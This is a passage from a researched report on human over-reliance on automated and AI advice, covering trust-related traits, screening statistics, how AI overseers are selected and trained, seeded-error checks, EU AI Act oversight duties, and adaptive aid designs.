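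It is also unclear whether high expectations are a risk or an advantage. *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014) cites earlier studies suggesting that expectations may explain why a change in an aid's capabilities alters some people's trust substantially and other people's only slightly. If people with high expectations adjust their trust more, they may over-rely on the aid at first but notice sooner when it gets worse. An organisation that treated a high expectation score as a warning sign could then single out the wrong people.

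### Self-confidence in doing the task unaided

Self-confidence here means a person's belief that they can do the task well without the aid, not their computer self-efficacy. In theory, people follow an aid when they trust it more than they trust themselves. The diabetes-app experiment fits this, although participants rated their trust and confidence only after choosing.

Drzakowski tested the idea in the luggage-screening experiment. Self-efficacy had no significant effect on whether students used the weapons detector or on how often they overruled its errors. The effect of trust also did not depend significantly on self-efficacy. Each analysis included only about 125 students, so it would probably have missed a correlation weaker than about .18.

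Confidence is more informative when an evaluator compares it with skill. Suppose two radiographers each say they are 90% sure of their unaided answers, but one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%. The first has good reason to overrule an aid that is right 80% of the time, whereas the second would do better to follow it. Both would get the same score on a confidence questionnaire. An evaluator who already collects unaided answers can detect the gap between confidence and accuracy by asking people how sure they are of each answer.

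### Disposition matters less after people have used the aid

Lee and See expected that a person's propensity to trust would matter less as the person got to know an aid. Merritt and Ilgen studied this change in *Not All Trust Is Created Equal* (2008) with 255 students who searched X-ray images of luggage for weapons. The students answered the same six questions about trust before and after using an automated aid.

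The questions were the same, but the two sets of answers reflected different kinds of trust. Students' propensity to trust machines had more weight in the answers they gave beforehand, while the machine's characteristics had more weight afterwards. Merritt and Ilgen call the earlier kind "dispositional trust" and the later kind "history-based trust".

Disposition may still affect later trust indirectly. *More Than a Feeling*, a paper on service robots, proposes that propensity to trust affects people's initial trust, which affects their trust after they have used the robot. Someone who starts out distrustful might also use an aid so rarely that they never see how good it is.

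Attitudes also seem to lose influence when people receive conflicting advice. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave participants an X-ray screening task with simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Participants often rejected advice from both. Among those who relied on advice, people who liked the automation more than the human came to rely on it relatively more during the first half of the task.

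Later in the task, neither liking nor trusting one adviser more than the other was significantly related to reliance. Merritt and colleagues suggest that reliance may work differently with two advisers than with one. Limiting the analysis to people who relied on advice also left out many of the most sceptical participants, whose attitudes might have continued to matter.

A propensity questionnaire may help an organisation predict how people will treat an aid in their first week, but there is much less reason to expect it to predict what they will do after six months.

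### Predicting how a person's trust will change

Two people who start with the same trust in an aid may respond differently to its mistakes. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, tried to predict these responses from a questionnaire covering 28 characteristics. Their 130 participants answered it, then completed 100 trials of a simulated surveillance task, in which they tracked a target while an imperfect detector warned them of threats. They rated their trust throughout.

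A statistical method that groups similar cases sorted participants into three types:

| Type | How trust changed | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision-makers | Fairly high, and adjusted steadily to the detector's performance | 91 |
| Disbelievers | Consistently low | 25 |
| Oscillators | Rose and fell sharply, so was hard to predict | 14 |

Seven characteristics differed significantly between the types. Oscillators scored highest on extraversion, positive mood and "masculinity", which in this questionnaire means support for traditional views of men and women, not the participant's own gender. Disbelievers scored highest on neuroticism, the tendency to feel emotions such as anxiety and anger. They scored lowest on intellect (broad interests and imagination), on expecting automation to improve their work, and on expecting it to be nearly perfect. Propensity to trust differed only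 marginally, though it might seem the most obvious predictor.

Chung and Yang used the seven characteristics to build a decision tree, a series of questions that leads to a prediction. It was right for 70.0% of people. Guessing that everyone was a Bayesian decision-maker, without using the questionnaire, would have been just as accurate, because 91 of the 130 participants were of that type.

The characteristics may still have some connection with trust. If none of the 28 mattered, we would expect only one or two to differ significantly by chance, and seven did. But Chung and Yang used the full sample to choose these seven before splitting it into one group to build the tree and another to test it. The test group had therefore already influenced the choice of characteristics, which tends to make a prediction look better than it would in a new group.

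The tree also predicts a pattern of trust ratings, which differs from over-reliance. A disbeliever might rarely follow wrong warnings but often ignore correct ones.

Hidalgo, Schuler and Yang (2024), in *Individual Characteristics and Operator Dependence Behaviors in Human-Automation Interaction*, compared 28 characteristics of 52 students with their behaviour in a similar task. The students used a joystick to keep a circle on target while a detector announced "danger" or "safe". They could check for the threat themselves, but only by leaving the tracking task to look at a set of photographs.

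Students were less likely to accept a "safe" signal without looking if they were more willing to take risks (*p* = .012), tended to put off decisions (*p* = .014) or tended to seek guidance from others (*p* = .047). A rational style of decision-making was also related to this behaviour (*p* = .023), but the direction is unclear because the paper describes the relationship as positive and prints a negative coefficient. No characteristic was related to how students responded to "danger" signals.

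These results could easily be due to chance. The researchers recorded five kinds of behaviour: accepting or rejecting each signal without looking, and checking the photographs. If they compared all five with all 28 characteristics, they made 140 comparisons. About seven of those would be significant at the 5% level even if no characteristic mattered, and the researchers report four. Hidalgo and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and call for larger samples.

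### What a weak predictor can do

A correlation is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the intended people a screen based on it would find. Suppose an organisation with 500 staff wants to find the 100 who are most prone to over-reliance. It gives everyone a questionnaire and selects the 100 with the highest scores. If it selected 100 people at random instead, it would expect to find 20 of the 100 most prone.

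If both the questionnaire scores and over-reliance are normally distributed, the top fifth on each lies more than 0.84 standard deviations above the average. The share of the worst fifth that the screen finds is

share found = Pr(*X* > 0.84 and *Y* > 0.84) ÷ 0.20,

where *X* is the questionnaire score and *Y* is over-reliance, both in standard deviations from the average. The probability depends on the correlation between them:

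| Correlation | Found, of the 100 most prone to over-reliance | Missed | Selected by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| .1 | 24 | 76 | 76 |
| .3 | 33 | 67 | 67 |
| .5 | 44 | 56 | 56 |

If a questionnaire has a correlation of .1 with the outcome it is meant to predict, an organisation that gives it to 500 people will find four more of the people it is looking for than it would by choosing at random. With a correlation of .3, which would be high for a questionnaire completed before people use an aid, the organisation will still miss two thirds of them.

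Combining weak predictors helps only modestly. Five unrelated characteristics that each correlate .1 with over-reliance have a combined correlation of √(5 × 0.1²), or about .22. Using all five, the screen would find 29 of the 100. Psychological traits usually overlap, so a screen using five real ones would probably find fewer.

A weak predictor can still be worth using if it takes almost no time or money and mistakes do little harm. If the people selected only receive an extra page of instructions, selecting 76 people unnecessarily hardly matters. Those mistakes would matter much more if the people selected lost access to the aid or were passed over for a job.

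### What a short trial can do

A short trial with the aid, including some wrong advice, measures over-reliance directly. The result is partly luck, especially if there are few wrong cases. The share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people is

reliability = *s*² ÷ {*s*² + [*m*(1 − *m*) − *s*²] ÷ *n*},

where *m* is the average over-reliance rate, *s* is the standard deviation of people's true rates and *n* is the number of wrong cases. The square root of the reliability is the correlation between the trial score and a person's true rate.

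Suppose that people follow 40% of wrong advice on average, and that their true rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The formula then gives:

| Wrong cases in the trial | Reliability | Correlation with true rate | Found, of the 100 most prone to over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | .34 | .58 | about 48 |
| 20 | .67 | .82 | about 66 |

If an aid is right 80% of the time, a trial needs about 25 cases to include five wrong ones. Even a trial this short would find about twice as many people as a questionnaire with a correlation of .1. If people differed less than in this example, the trial would need more cases to do as well.

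The calculation assumes that people treat the aid in the trial as they would at work. Most people in the browser-extension experiment, and most operators of the simulated pasteurisation plant, kept to one way of working throughout a session. But neither experiment shows that people behave the same way months later, and staff may check more carefully when they know they are being tested. An organisation can test the assumption by comparing trial scores with how the same people respond to seeded errors several months later.

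### A rule for choosing what to measure

A characteristic is worth measuring if it meets three conditions:

1. It improves predictions of behaviour beyond what a short trial with the aid already provides.
2. The improvement holds in a new sample.
3. The organisation can lawfully use it for the intended purpose.

A characteristic can be related to over-reliance and still fail the first condition. Suppose that a trial score correlates .5 with later over-reliance, and that a propensity questionnaire correlates .2 with both. The trial alone explains 25% of the variation in later over-reliance. Adding the questionnaire raises this to 26%, so the screen would still find about 44 of the 100 people. Even if the questionnaire were unrelated to the trial score, the two together would find only about 46. None of the experiments in this section compared a questionnaire with a short trial in this way,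 so it is not known whether any existing scale meets the first condition.

The second condition guards against chance results. If researchers study 52 people and fit a regression using 28 characteristics unrelated to the outcome, it will explain about 55% of the variation (28 ÷ 51) on average. With 130 people, it will still explain about 22%. This fit disappears when researchers apply the same equation to new people. An organisation should choose its questions and scoring formula using one group of staff, then test both unchanged on a separate group. It should also compare the result with the simplest possible guess, which was as accurate as the decision tree in the surveillance experiment.

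The third condition depends on the country and on how the organisation will use the answer. Using gender or age to decide who gets a job raises different legal questions from using them to check whether an aid works equally well for everyone. Psychological questionnaires can also raise legal questions. Questions about neuroticism cover anxiety and low mood, so an employer that uses them may be collecting information about its employees' mental health. Trial scores need the same care, because a trial that disadvantages people with a particular disability could be discriminatory.

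When a trial is impossible, for example because the aid does not exist yet, a six-item propensity questionnaire is quick to complete and may give some indication of who will be wary of the aid in the first few days. Once people are using the aid, the organisation should check whether the questionnaire still adds anything to the record of what they do, and drop it if it does not.

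## Choosing and training the people who oversee an AI system

An overseer checks an AI system's outputs and can correct or stop it. A short trial is likely to reveal more of the people who follow wrong advice than a questionnaire would, so an organisation can choose its overseers in much the same way. The work has four steps:

1. Define which errors the overseer must catch.
2. Test candidates on outputs that contain those errors.
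3. Train the people selected on the same kinds of error.
4. Keep checking how many errors they catch at work.

### Defining the errors

Suppose a hospital's AI system marks suspicious areas on X-rays, and the hospital tells the people overseeing it to "check the AI". They must decide whether each marked area really is suspicious and search the rest of the image for anything the system missed. Someone may be good at one of these jobs and poor at the other.

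Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants. In one of these, Matzen and colleagues found that people had more trouble noticing a target the AI had missed than spotting a false alarm. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram study, less experienced radiologists more often accepted suggestions that overstated the risk, but omission errors were similar at every level of experience. Choosing the most experienced readers might therefore protect patients from false alarms but not from missed tumours. With only 27 radiologists in the study, though, a difference in omission errors could easily have gone undetected.

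An overseer may also catch technical errors but accept unfair recommendations. Romeo and Conti describe experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in which people decided whether to end teachers' contracts. When scores were low, participants were more inclined to end the contracts of teachers with Moroccan-sounding names than those of Dutch teachers with similar scores. If an employer wants its overseers to stop discrimination, the test should include cases like these.

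For each kind of error, the organisation should write down how often it occurs, how much harm it does and what an overseer would need to see to recognise it. Sometimes this reveals a problem with the job that better selection cannot fix. For example, a benefits officer who sees a recommended payment but not the claimant's payslip cannot tell that the system misread the payslip.

### Testing candidates

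Candidates should judge realistic outputs, some of them wrong, with the information and time they would have on the job. The evaluator should count both the errors candidates catch and the correct outputs they reject, because a candidate who rejects everything will catch every error.

An interview is a poor way to judge how much a candidate will rely on an AI system. Romeo and Conti describe a study by Gaube and colleagues in which radiologists rated AI advice as lower in quality but relied on it anyway. A candidate who sounds sceptical of AI in an interview may also rely on its advice at work.

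Confidence can also be a poor guide to accuracy. In a study by Bond and colleagues, 30 physicians read electrocardiograms. Wrong automated diagnoses reduced accuracy from about 85% to 42% among cardiology fellows and from 86% to 27% among the other physicians. Confidence predicted accuracy only among the fellows.

Even a direct test will give the wrong result for some people. Suppose it contains 40 errors and candidates must catch at least 28 (70%) to pass. A candidate who would catch 75% in the long run has about an 18% chance of failing, while one who would catch only 60% has about a 13% chance of passing. With 80 errors and the same 70% pass mark, these chances fall to about 12% and 4%. An employer that cannot give everyone the longer test could retest, with new cases, only the candidates who score near the pass mark.

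### Why gender and age are poor grounds for selection

Romeo and Conti list female gender among the factors that protect against automation bias, but they cite only one study for this, the wound-care experiment by Kücking and colleagues. The same experiment found no significant effect of age. A small average gender difference would barely help an employer choose between two candidates, and testing both gives much better information.

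Selecting overseers by gender or age is also generally unlawful. In the European Union, Directive 2006/54/EC prohibits sex discrimination in access to employment, including selection criteria, and in training and working conditions, so it also covers employers that assign existing staff to oversight. Directive 2000/78/EC sets similar rules for age.

Both directives allow exceptions for genuine occupational requirements. Directive 2000/78/EC also lets member states permit some differences in treatment by age if they serve a legitimate aim and are appropriate and necessary. A small average difference in over-reliance between groups is unlikely to justify an exception, because the employer can test each candidate for it directly.

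A test can discriminate indirectly if it puts one group at a particular disadvantage without good reason. For example, a strict time limit might exclude more older candidates than younger ones. The employer could defend the limit more easily if overseers face the same time pressure at work. Directive 2000/78/EC also requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for disabled candidates, such as a screen reader.

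### Practising with an aid that fails

The simplest training is to tell people that the system makes mistakes. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether people also need to experience those mistakes. They asked 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system, and excluded one who did not follow the instructions. When an automated aid detected a fault, it sounded an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the aid by clicking to see readings such as tank levels and gas flows.

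The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, the aid handled all ten faults correctly for one group but failed to report two of the ten for the second group. The experimenter gave students feedback on the faults they had detected, so that the second group would notice both failures.

The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid failed to report the 10th and 13th faults, and misdiagnosed the 14th.

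| | Warning only | Warning and practice with missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Students who overlooked the first unreported fault | 80% | 18% |
| Students who overlooked the second unreported fault | 22% | 18% |

The warning alone did little to prepare students for the first failure. By the second, the warned group and the group that had practised performed almost equally, perhaps because the warned students had learned from the first failure what the others had learned in practice. An organisation that relies on warnings may therefore leave its overseers to learn from a real failure, which could be serious.

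Practice with missed alarms did not help students recognise a wrong diagnosis. About 74% of all students carried out the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper in which students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent. Training should therefore include every kind of error that the overseer must catch.

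Overseers may need practice in interpreting evidence as well as reminders to look at it. A fifth of the students who carried out the wrong repair had looked at all the readings they needed to disprove the diagnosis.

The experiment was small. The percentages for the first unreported fault correspond to 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference is wide, from about 19 to 81 percentage points. The students trained and took the test on the same day, so the results do not show how long the benefit lasts.

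*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded, more pessimistically, that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The two findings are compatible, because practice greatly reduced one kind of error on one occasion, but some trained students still overlooked the fault.

### Teaching overseers about AI and the task

Newer research has tested several other kinds of training. Romeo and Conti conclude that a better understanding of AI's capabilities and limits reduces automation bias, but they cite only two studies for this. In one, Kupfer and colleagues asked 93 people to select job candidates with the help of an AI dashboard. Participants who had learned about its potential errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly, and more thorough checking was associated with more accurate decisions. Emphasising participants' responsibility for the decision did not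 significantly change how much they checked.

In Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country survey, automation bias appeared among people with a little background in AI. This is a reason to test overseers after an introductory course rather than assume the course helped.

General messages about AI may have little effect. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave 92 radiologists positive or negative information about AI before they read mammograms, and found no significant difference in their decisions. Teaching people about the task looks more promising. In a study with only 40 participants, Dikmen and Burns gave students information about lending, and the students relied less on an AI system's wrong predictions about loans.

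The order of examples in training may also matter. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Nourani and colleagues with 116 people. Those who saw the system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated it. Nourani and colleagues propose showing people both correct and incorrect outputs before they start using a system. Training that shows only failures could replace over-reliance with under-reliance, so the employer should also check how often trained overseers reject correct outputs.

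People do not always learn from experience to reject a poor system's advice. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how it worked and several rounds of use. The spacecraft students, by contrast, improved after a single failure, possibly because they had independent readings that could reveal an unreported fault. Training will probably help less if overseers have no such evidence.

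### Why explanations often fail to reduce over-reliance

An organisation might hope to avoid some of this training by choosing an AI system that explains its recommendations. The experiments in Romeo and Conti's review give little support for this:

- Naiseh and colleagues tested four types of explanation with 41 people who screened chemotherapy prescriptions. Offering different types did not significantly improve their ability to detect wrong recommendations.
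- Cecil and colleagues ran a personnel-selection experiment with 1,403 people. Complex explanations added to their mental load, and explanations did not reduce the harm from wrong advice.
- Jacobs and colleagues studied 220 psychiatrists choosing antidepressants. Explanations that contained little information were particularly misleading when the AI was wrong.
- Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave radiologists heat maps that highlighted parts of a mammogram. The maps improved accuracy when the AI was right, but tended to encourage over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because readers concentrated on the highlighted areas.

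An explanation can make a recommendation more convincing without making it easier to check. Suppose a system recommends rejecting a loan because the applicant's income is too low. If the system misread the income, its explanation will contain the same mistake and still sound plausible. A link to the payslip would help more, because the overseer could compare the income on it with the figure the system used.

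In an experiment where 731 people solved mazes with an AI system's help, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced over-reliance under some conditions. Romeo and Conti report that explanations had little effect when both the task and the explanation were easy, or when both were difficult. People had more to gain from an easy explanation of a difficult task, because it saved them more effort. An organisation should therefore test whether an explanation helps its own overseers catch errors, even if they say they like it. "Adapting the aid to the person" discusses other changes to the interface.

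### Running a seeded-error check

Overseers may perform well in a selection test and then become less careful at work. To check for this, an employer can plant known mistakes among the system's real outputs and record how many each overseer catches. Airports test security screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

The employer should tell overseers that it will plant errors in the system's output, but not when. The errors should resemble the system's real ones, and someone must be able to remove them before they do harm. If an overseer approves a planted overdose, for example, the prescription must never reach the pharmacy. Overseers should learn soon afterwards which errors they missed.

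Suppose an overseer catches 30 of 40 seeded errors. The catch rate is 75%, but another 40 errors might give a different result. A 95% confidence interval for the long-run rate is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of errors and *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 0.75 and *n* = 40, the interval runs from about 60% to 86%. The employer can't yet tell whether this person misses one error in seven or two in five.

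The check also needs to measure false rejections. A second reviewer could examine a random sample of the outputs the overseer rejected. Without this measure, overseers could improve their scores by rejecting anything slightly unusual, and the organisation would lose much of the system's benefit.

### Comparing overseers without ranking them on chance

If 20 overseers who would each catch 75% of errors in the long run are tested on 40 planted errors each, the top scorer will typically catch about 35 and the bottom scorer about 25. A manager who saw only these scores might reward the top scorer and retrain the bottom one, although they are equally good.

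To avoid this, the employer can first estimate how much of the variation is due to chance. With an average catch rate of 75% and 40 errors each, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 6.8 percentage points. If the overseers' actual scores have a standard deviation of 10.5 points, the share of the variation that reflects real differences is

(10.5² − 6.8²) ÷ 10.5² ≈ 0.58.

The employer can then move each score towards the average:

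estimated rate = average + 0.58 × (score − average)

The estimated rate would be about 68% for an overseer who caught 25 of 40 (62.5%) and about 82% for one who caught 35 (87.5%). The estimates are closer together than the scores because extreme scores are usually partly due to luck. People who had the same number of cases stay in the same order, so the employer should still avoid publishing a ranking.

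It is more useful to check whether each person meets the standard for the job. If the standard is catching 70% of errors, an overseer who caught 30 of 40 might not meet it, and should be tested on more cases. For an overseer who caught 18 of 40, the 95% confidence interval is about 31% to 60%, which is strong evidence of a problem. Before acting, the manager should check whether that person had harder cases or less time.

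Comparisons between groups also need to account for differences between individuals. Suppose ten women catch 80% of their seeded errors and ten men catch 73%, with 40 errors per person. If the employer treats the results as 400 independent cases per group, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 13 points, which suggests a real difference. But one person's 40 results are not independent, because some people are generally better at catching errors than others. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 10.5 points, treating each person as one observation gives an interval from about −3 to 17 points, which is consistent with no difference between women and men.

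Seeding more errors per person would make individual scores more precise, but comparing groups reliably mainly requires more people. Every group should receive the same seeded errors, or a random selection from the same set, so that no group gets easier cases.

If a difference between men and women persists, it is a reason to examine training, workload and equipment. For example, the men may mostly work nights, when there are fewer colleagues to ask. The employer still cannot tell from the difference which individuals need help.

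### How testing can change vigilance

A seeded-error check can change the behaviour it measures. In the spacecraft experiment, the share of warned students who overlooked an unreported fault fell from 80% to 22% after a single failure. Overseers who keep finding seeded errors may become more alert in the same way.

Suppose an overseer reviews 100 outputs a day and the system makes one error in every 500. Over 60 working days, the overseer will see about 12 real errors. Planting 40 more as a test raises the total to 52, so errors appear nearly every day instead of about once a week. A 75% catch rate in this test may overestimate what the overseer would achieve without the planted errors.

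Planting errors to test overseers makes them more alert, but the effect may fade when the test ends. The share of errors they catch during a three-month test may therefore not hold for the rest of the year. Planting errors at a low rate all year would give a more realistic measure and might also keep overseers alert.

Too many seeded errors could make overseers distrust the system and reject more of its correct outputs. Overseers may also learn to recognise the seeded errors and look only for those, or assume that a real emergency is another test. To find the best rate, the employer could randomly assign teams to different seeding rates and compare how many real errors a later audit finds in each team's work.

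### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act places duties on providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them professionally. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and certain systems in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026.

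| Article | Who must act | Main duty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Support the development of staff's AI literacy | Already applies, with new wording since 27 July 2026 |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design systems so that people can oversee them effectively | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign oversight to suitable people | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |

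According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendments delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months for Annex III uses and 12 months for Annex I products. The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the system's output automatically. But awareness may not be enough. All the students in the spacecraft experiment were warned that the aid might fail, and most of those who received only this warning missed the first unreported fault.

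Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. Authority matters because an overseer who spots an error but needs a manager's permission to stop the system may act too late. The article sets no minimum rate for catching errors, but a deployer could use results from selection tests and seeded-error checks as evidence of competence.

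Article 4 of the EU AI Act previously required organisations to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy as far as they could. They must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. According to the amending regulation, the old duty did not suit every organisation and was a particular burden for smaller ones. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the new duty as an obligation of means, which requires effort rather than a set result.

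*AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, confirms that Article 4 does not require a certificate or standard course. It also covers contractors who use AI on an organisation's behalf. The regulator recommends that organisations keep records of their training, evaluate it and offer refresher courses. It warns that a lack of AI literacy may count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. A record of attendance can show that an organisation provided training, but it is weak evidence that an overseer is competent under Article 26.

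A new paragraph allows the European Commission to limit high-risk requirements, such as Article 14, for some Annex I products if other EU laws already provide equivalent protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. For AI in machinery, the amendments move the main requirements into separate machinery rules, which should apply by 2 August 2028.

### Whether oversight rules assume abilities people lack

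Some critics doubt that such rules can work. Walter (2023), in a policy brief written before the EU adopted the Act, cites Green among the researchers who found that people often judge algorithms' advice poorly. Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and argued that they rely on people to detect and correct an algorithm's errors, although the evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably. Green also argued that the policies make faulty algorithms easier to adopt, because agencies and vendors can present the overseer as a safeguard and avoid responsibility for the harm.

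Green therefore wants institutions rather than individual overseers to bear the main responsibility. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the proposal before the agency could adopt it.

The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch 2/2025* (2025) similarly warns that human oversight can give false reassurance, creating unfounded expectations among the organisations that use automated decision-making and the people whom the decisions affect.

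The best reply to Green is that people's ability to oversee AI varies and organisations can measure it. The Parliament Magazine article accepts that oversight often fails, but notes that millions of people have easily spotted factual errors by language models. It calls for the law to require tests of human oversight. Walter similarly recommends using human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the particular case. The spacecraft experiment supports this approach, since similar students performed very differently with and without practice, and did well on one kind of error but badly on another.

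This reply answers Green's first objection better than the second. Suppose an AI system makes 50 errors in every 1,000 decisions. An agency considers replacing it with a cheaper system that makes 100, because an overseer will check the decisions:

| | Errors left per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|
| Better system, no overseer | 50 |
| Cheaper system, overseer catches 75% | 25 |
| Cheaper system, overseer catches 20% | 80 |

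A good overseer halves the agency's errors, but a poor one leaves it with more errors than if it had kept the better system and employed no overseer. The agency can use a test to tell the two apart, but testing helps only if it acts on the result. Before adopting the system, it should therefore decide what share of errors its overseers need to catch. It should then publish their combined results and stop using the system if they fall short and further training does not help.

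## Adapting the aid to the person

An employer can choose and train its overseers, but a bank cannot choose its chatbot's users in the same way, and a hospital cannot train every patient. Even trained overseers will differ in how much wrong advice they follow. Changing the aid itself may help, and an organisation can do this in three ways:

| Approach | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
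| One design for everyone | All users give their own answer before they see the advice | Easy to test, and needs no data on individuals | Costs careful users as much time as careless ones |
| Settings chosen by the user | Users can turn a "my answer first" option on or off | Users keep control | People who over-rely may turn the checks off |
| Adjustment to observed behaviour | The aid asks for a first answer only from people who often follow wrong advice | Puts checks where they prevent most errors | Needs data on each person, and may misjudge them |

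### Designs that make people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt quick judgements and push people to think about a decision. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replaced it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI system suggested replacements, but on a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the right ingredient to remove.

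The researchers compared three forcing designs:

- Participants gave their own answer, then saw the advice and could change their mind.
- Participants waited 30 seconds for the advice.
- Participants saw the advice only if they clicked a button.

Two ordinary designs showed the advice and an explanation immediately, and in another condition participants worked without AI. The analysis covered 199 people, each of whom worked under two randomly chosen conditions.

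| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: followed its choice of ingredient to remove | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: picked the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: whole replacement correct | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| All meals: whole replacement correct | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy that participants lost by seeing its advice in the ordinary way. They did not improve accuracy across all meals. For the whole replacement, over-reliance fell from 30% to 26%, but this difference was not statistically significant.

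Buçinca and colleagues also compared people with high and low need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. The forcing designs reduced agreement with the AI's wrong ingredient from 77% to 57% in the high group. In the low group, agreement fell from 50% to 37%, but this drop was not statistically significant. They conclude that the designs mainly benefited people who like to think hard.

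This conclusion is less secure than it sounds because the researchers did not report testing whether the two effects differed. Both groups became significantly better at picking the right ingredient when the AI was wrong (from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group), but only the high group became significantly better at getting the whole replacement right.

The low group agreed with wrong advice less often, but this also did not reflect better judgement. With the ordinary designs, its members made a different mistake of their own 38% of the time, compared with 16% in the high group.

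When the AI was wrong, participants tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Users who choose their own settings may therefore choose the design that protects them least. The design with a button came closest to giving users a choice, and its results did not differ significantly from those of the other forcing designs. However, participants could choose only when to see the advice and could not switch to a design that showed it immediately.

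### How an aid can adjust to one user

An aid that adapts to a user's behaviour repeatedly estimates how often that user follows wrong advice and adjusts how it gives advice in response. The estimate requires cases where the advice is known to be wrong, either because the organisation deliberately inserted the error or because the outcome later revealed it.

With few such cases, the aid should combine the user's record with what is known about people in general:

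estimated over-reliance rate = (wrong advice followed + *a*) ÷ (wrong advice seen + *a* + *b*)

Here *a* and *b* describe the whole group of users. If people follow 40% of wrong advice on average and their true rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, *a* is about 3.9 and *b* about 5.8. The estimate for a new user starts at 40%. If they follow the first two wrong recommendations, it rises to 50%, and if they reject both, it falls to 33%. After 20 wrong recommendations, the estimate is 53% for someone who followed 12 and 23% for someone who followed 3.

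The aid can then delay its advice to give the user time to study the case, require the user's own answer first, or withhold a recommendation when it is uncertain. Withholding prevents the user from following a wrong recommendation, but it also loses the benefit of a correct one.

Suppose two users each judge 200 cases with an aid that is wrong on 20. Suppose also that a prompt asks for the user's own answer before each recommendation, and that this takes 15 seconds per case and halves the number of wrong recommendations the user follows.

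| | User who follows 60% of wrong advice | User who follows 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations followed, no prompt | 12 | 3 |
| Errors the prompt prevents | 6 | 1.5 |
| Time the prompt takes | 50 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Time per error prevented | about 8 minutes | about 33 minutes |

Spending 33 minutes to prevent one error may be worthwhile if the errors are overdoses, but probably not if they are misfiled invoices. The prompt may also make people reject correct advice. If each user rejected an extra 2% of the 180 correct recommendations and got those cases wrong, the prompt would cause 3.6 new errors per user. The first user would still make 2.4 fewer errors overall, but the second would make 2.1 more.

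Deciding which cases to prompt on can matter as much as deciding which users to prompt. Suppose the aid's 40 least certain recommendations include 16 of the 20 wrong ones. Prompting only on those 40 would take each user 10 minutes and prevent 4.8 errors for the first user and 1.2 for the second. This gives most of the benefit of prompting on every recommendation in a fifth of the time, and it requires no data on individuals.

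### An experiment with tailored advice

*Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025) tested an aid that adjusted to each user's over-reliance. Participants spent 20 minutes solving logic puzzles in which they chose medicines for sick aliens. An AI system recommended the best medicine for 60% of the puzzles, a second-best one for 20% and a wrong one for 20%.

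In the first experiment, with 147 participants, the researchers added "probe questions" on which the AI was deliberately wrong. They used these to predict whether a person would be in the half of participants who over-relied most during the first ten minutes. Responses to two probes predicted this with 92% accuracy, and adding personality scores or response times did not improve the prediction. Easy probes worked better than hard ones, because even careful people may follow the AI on hard questions.

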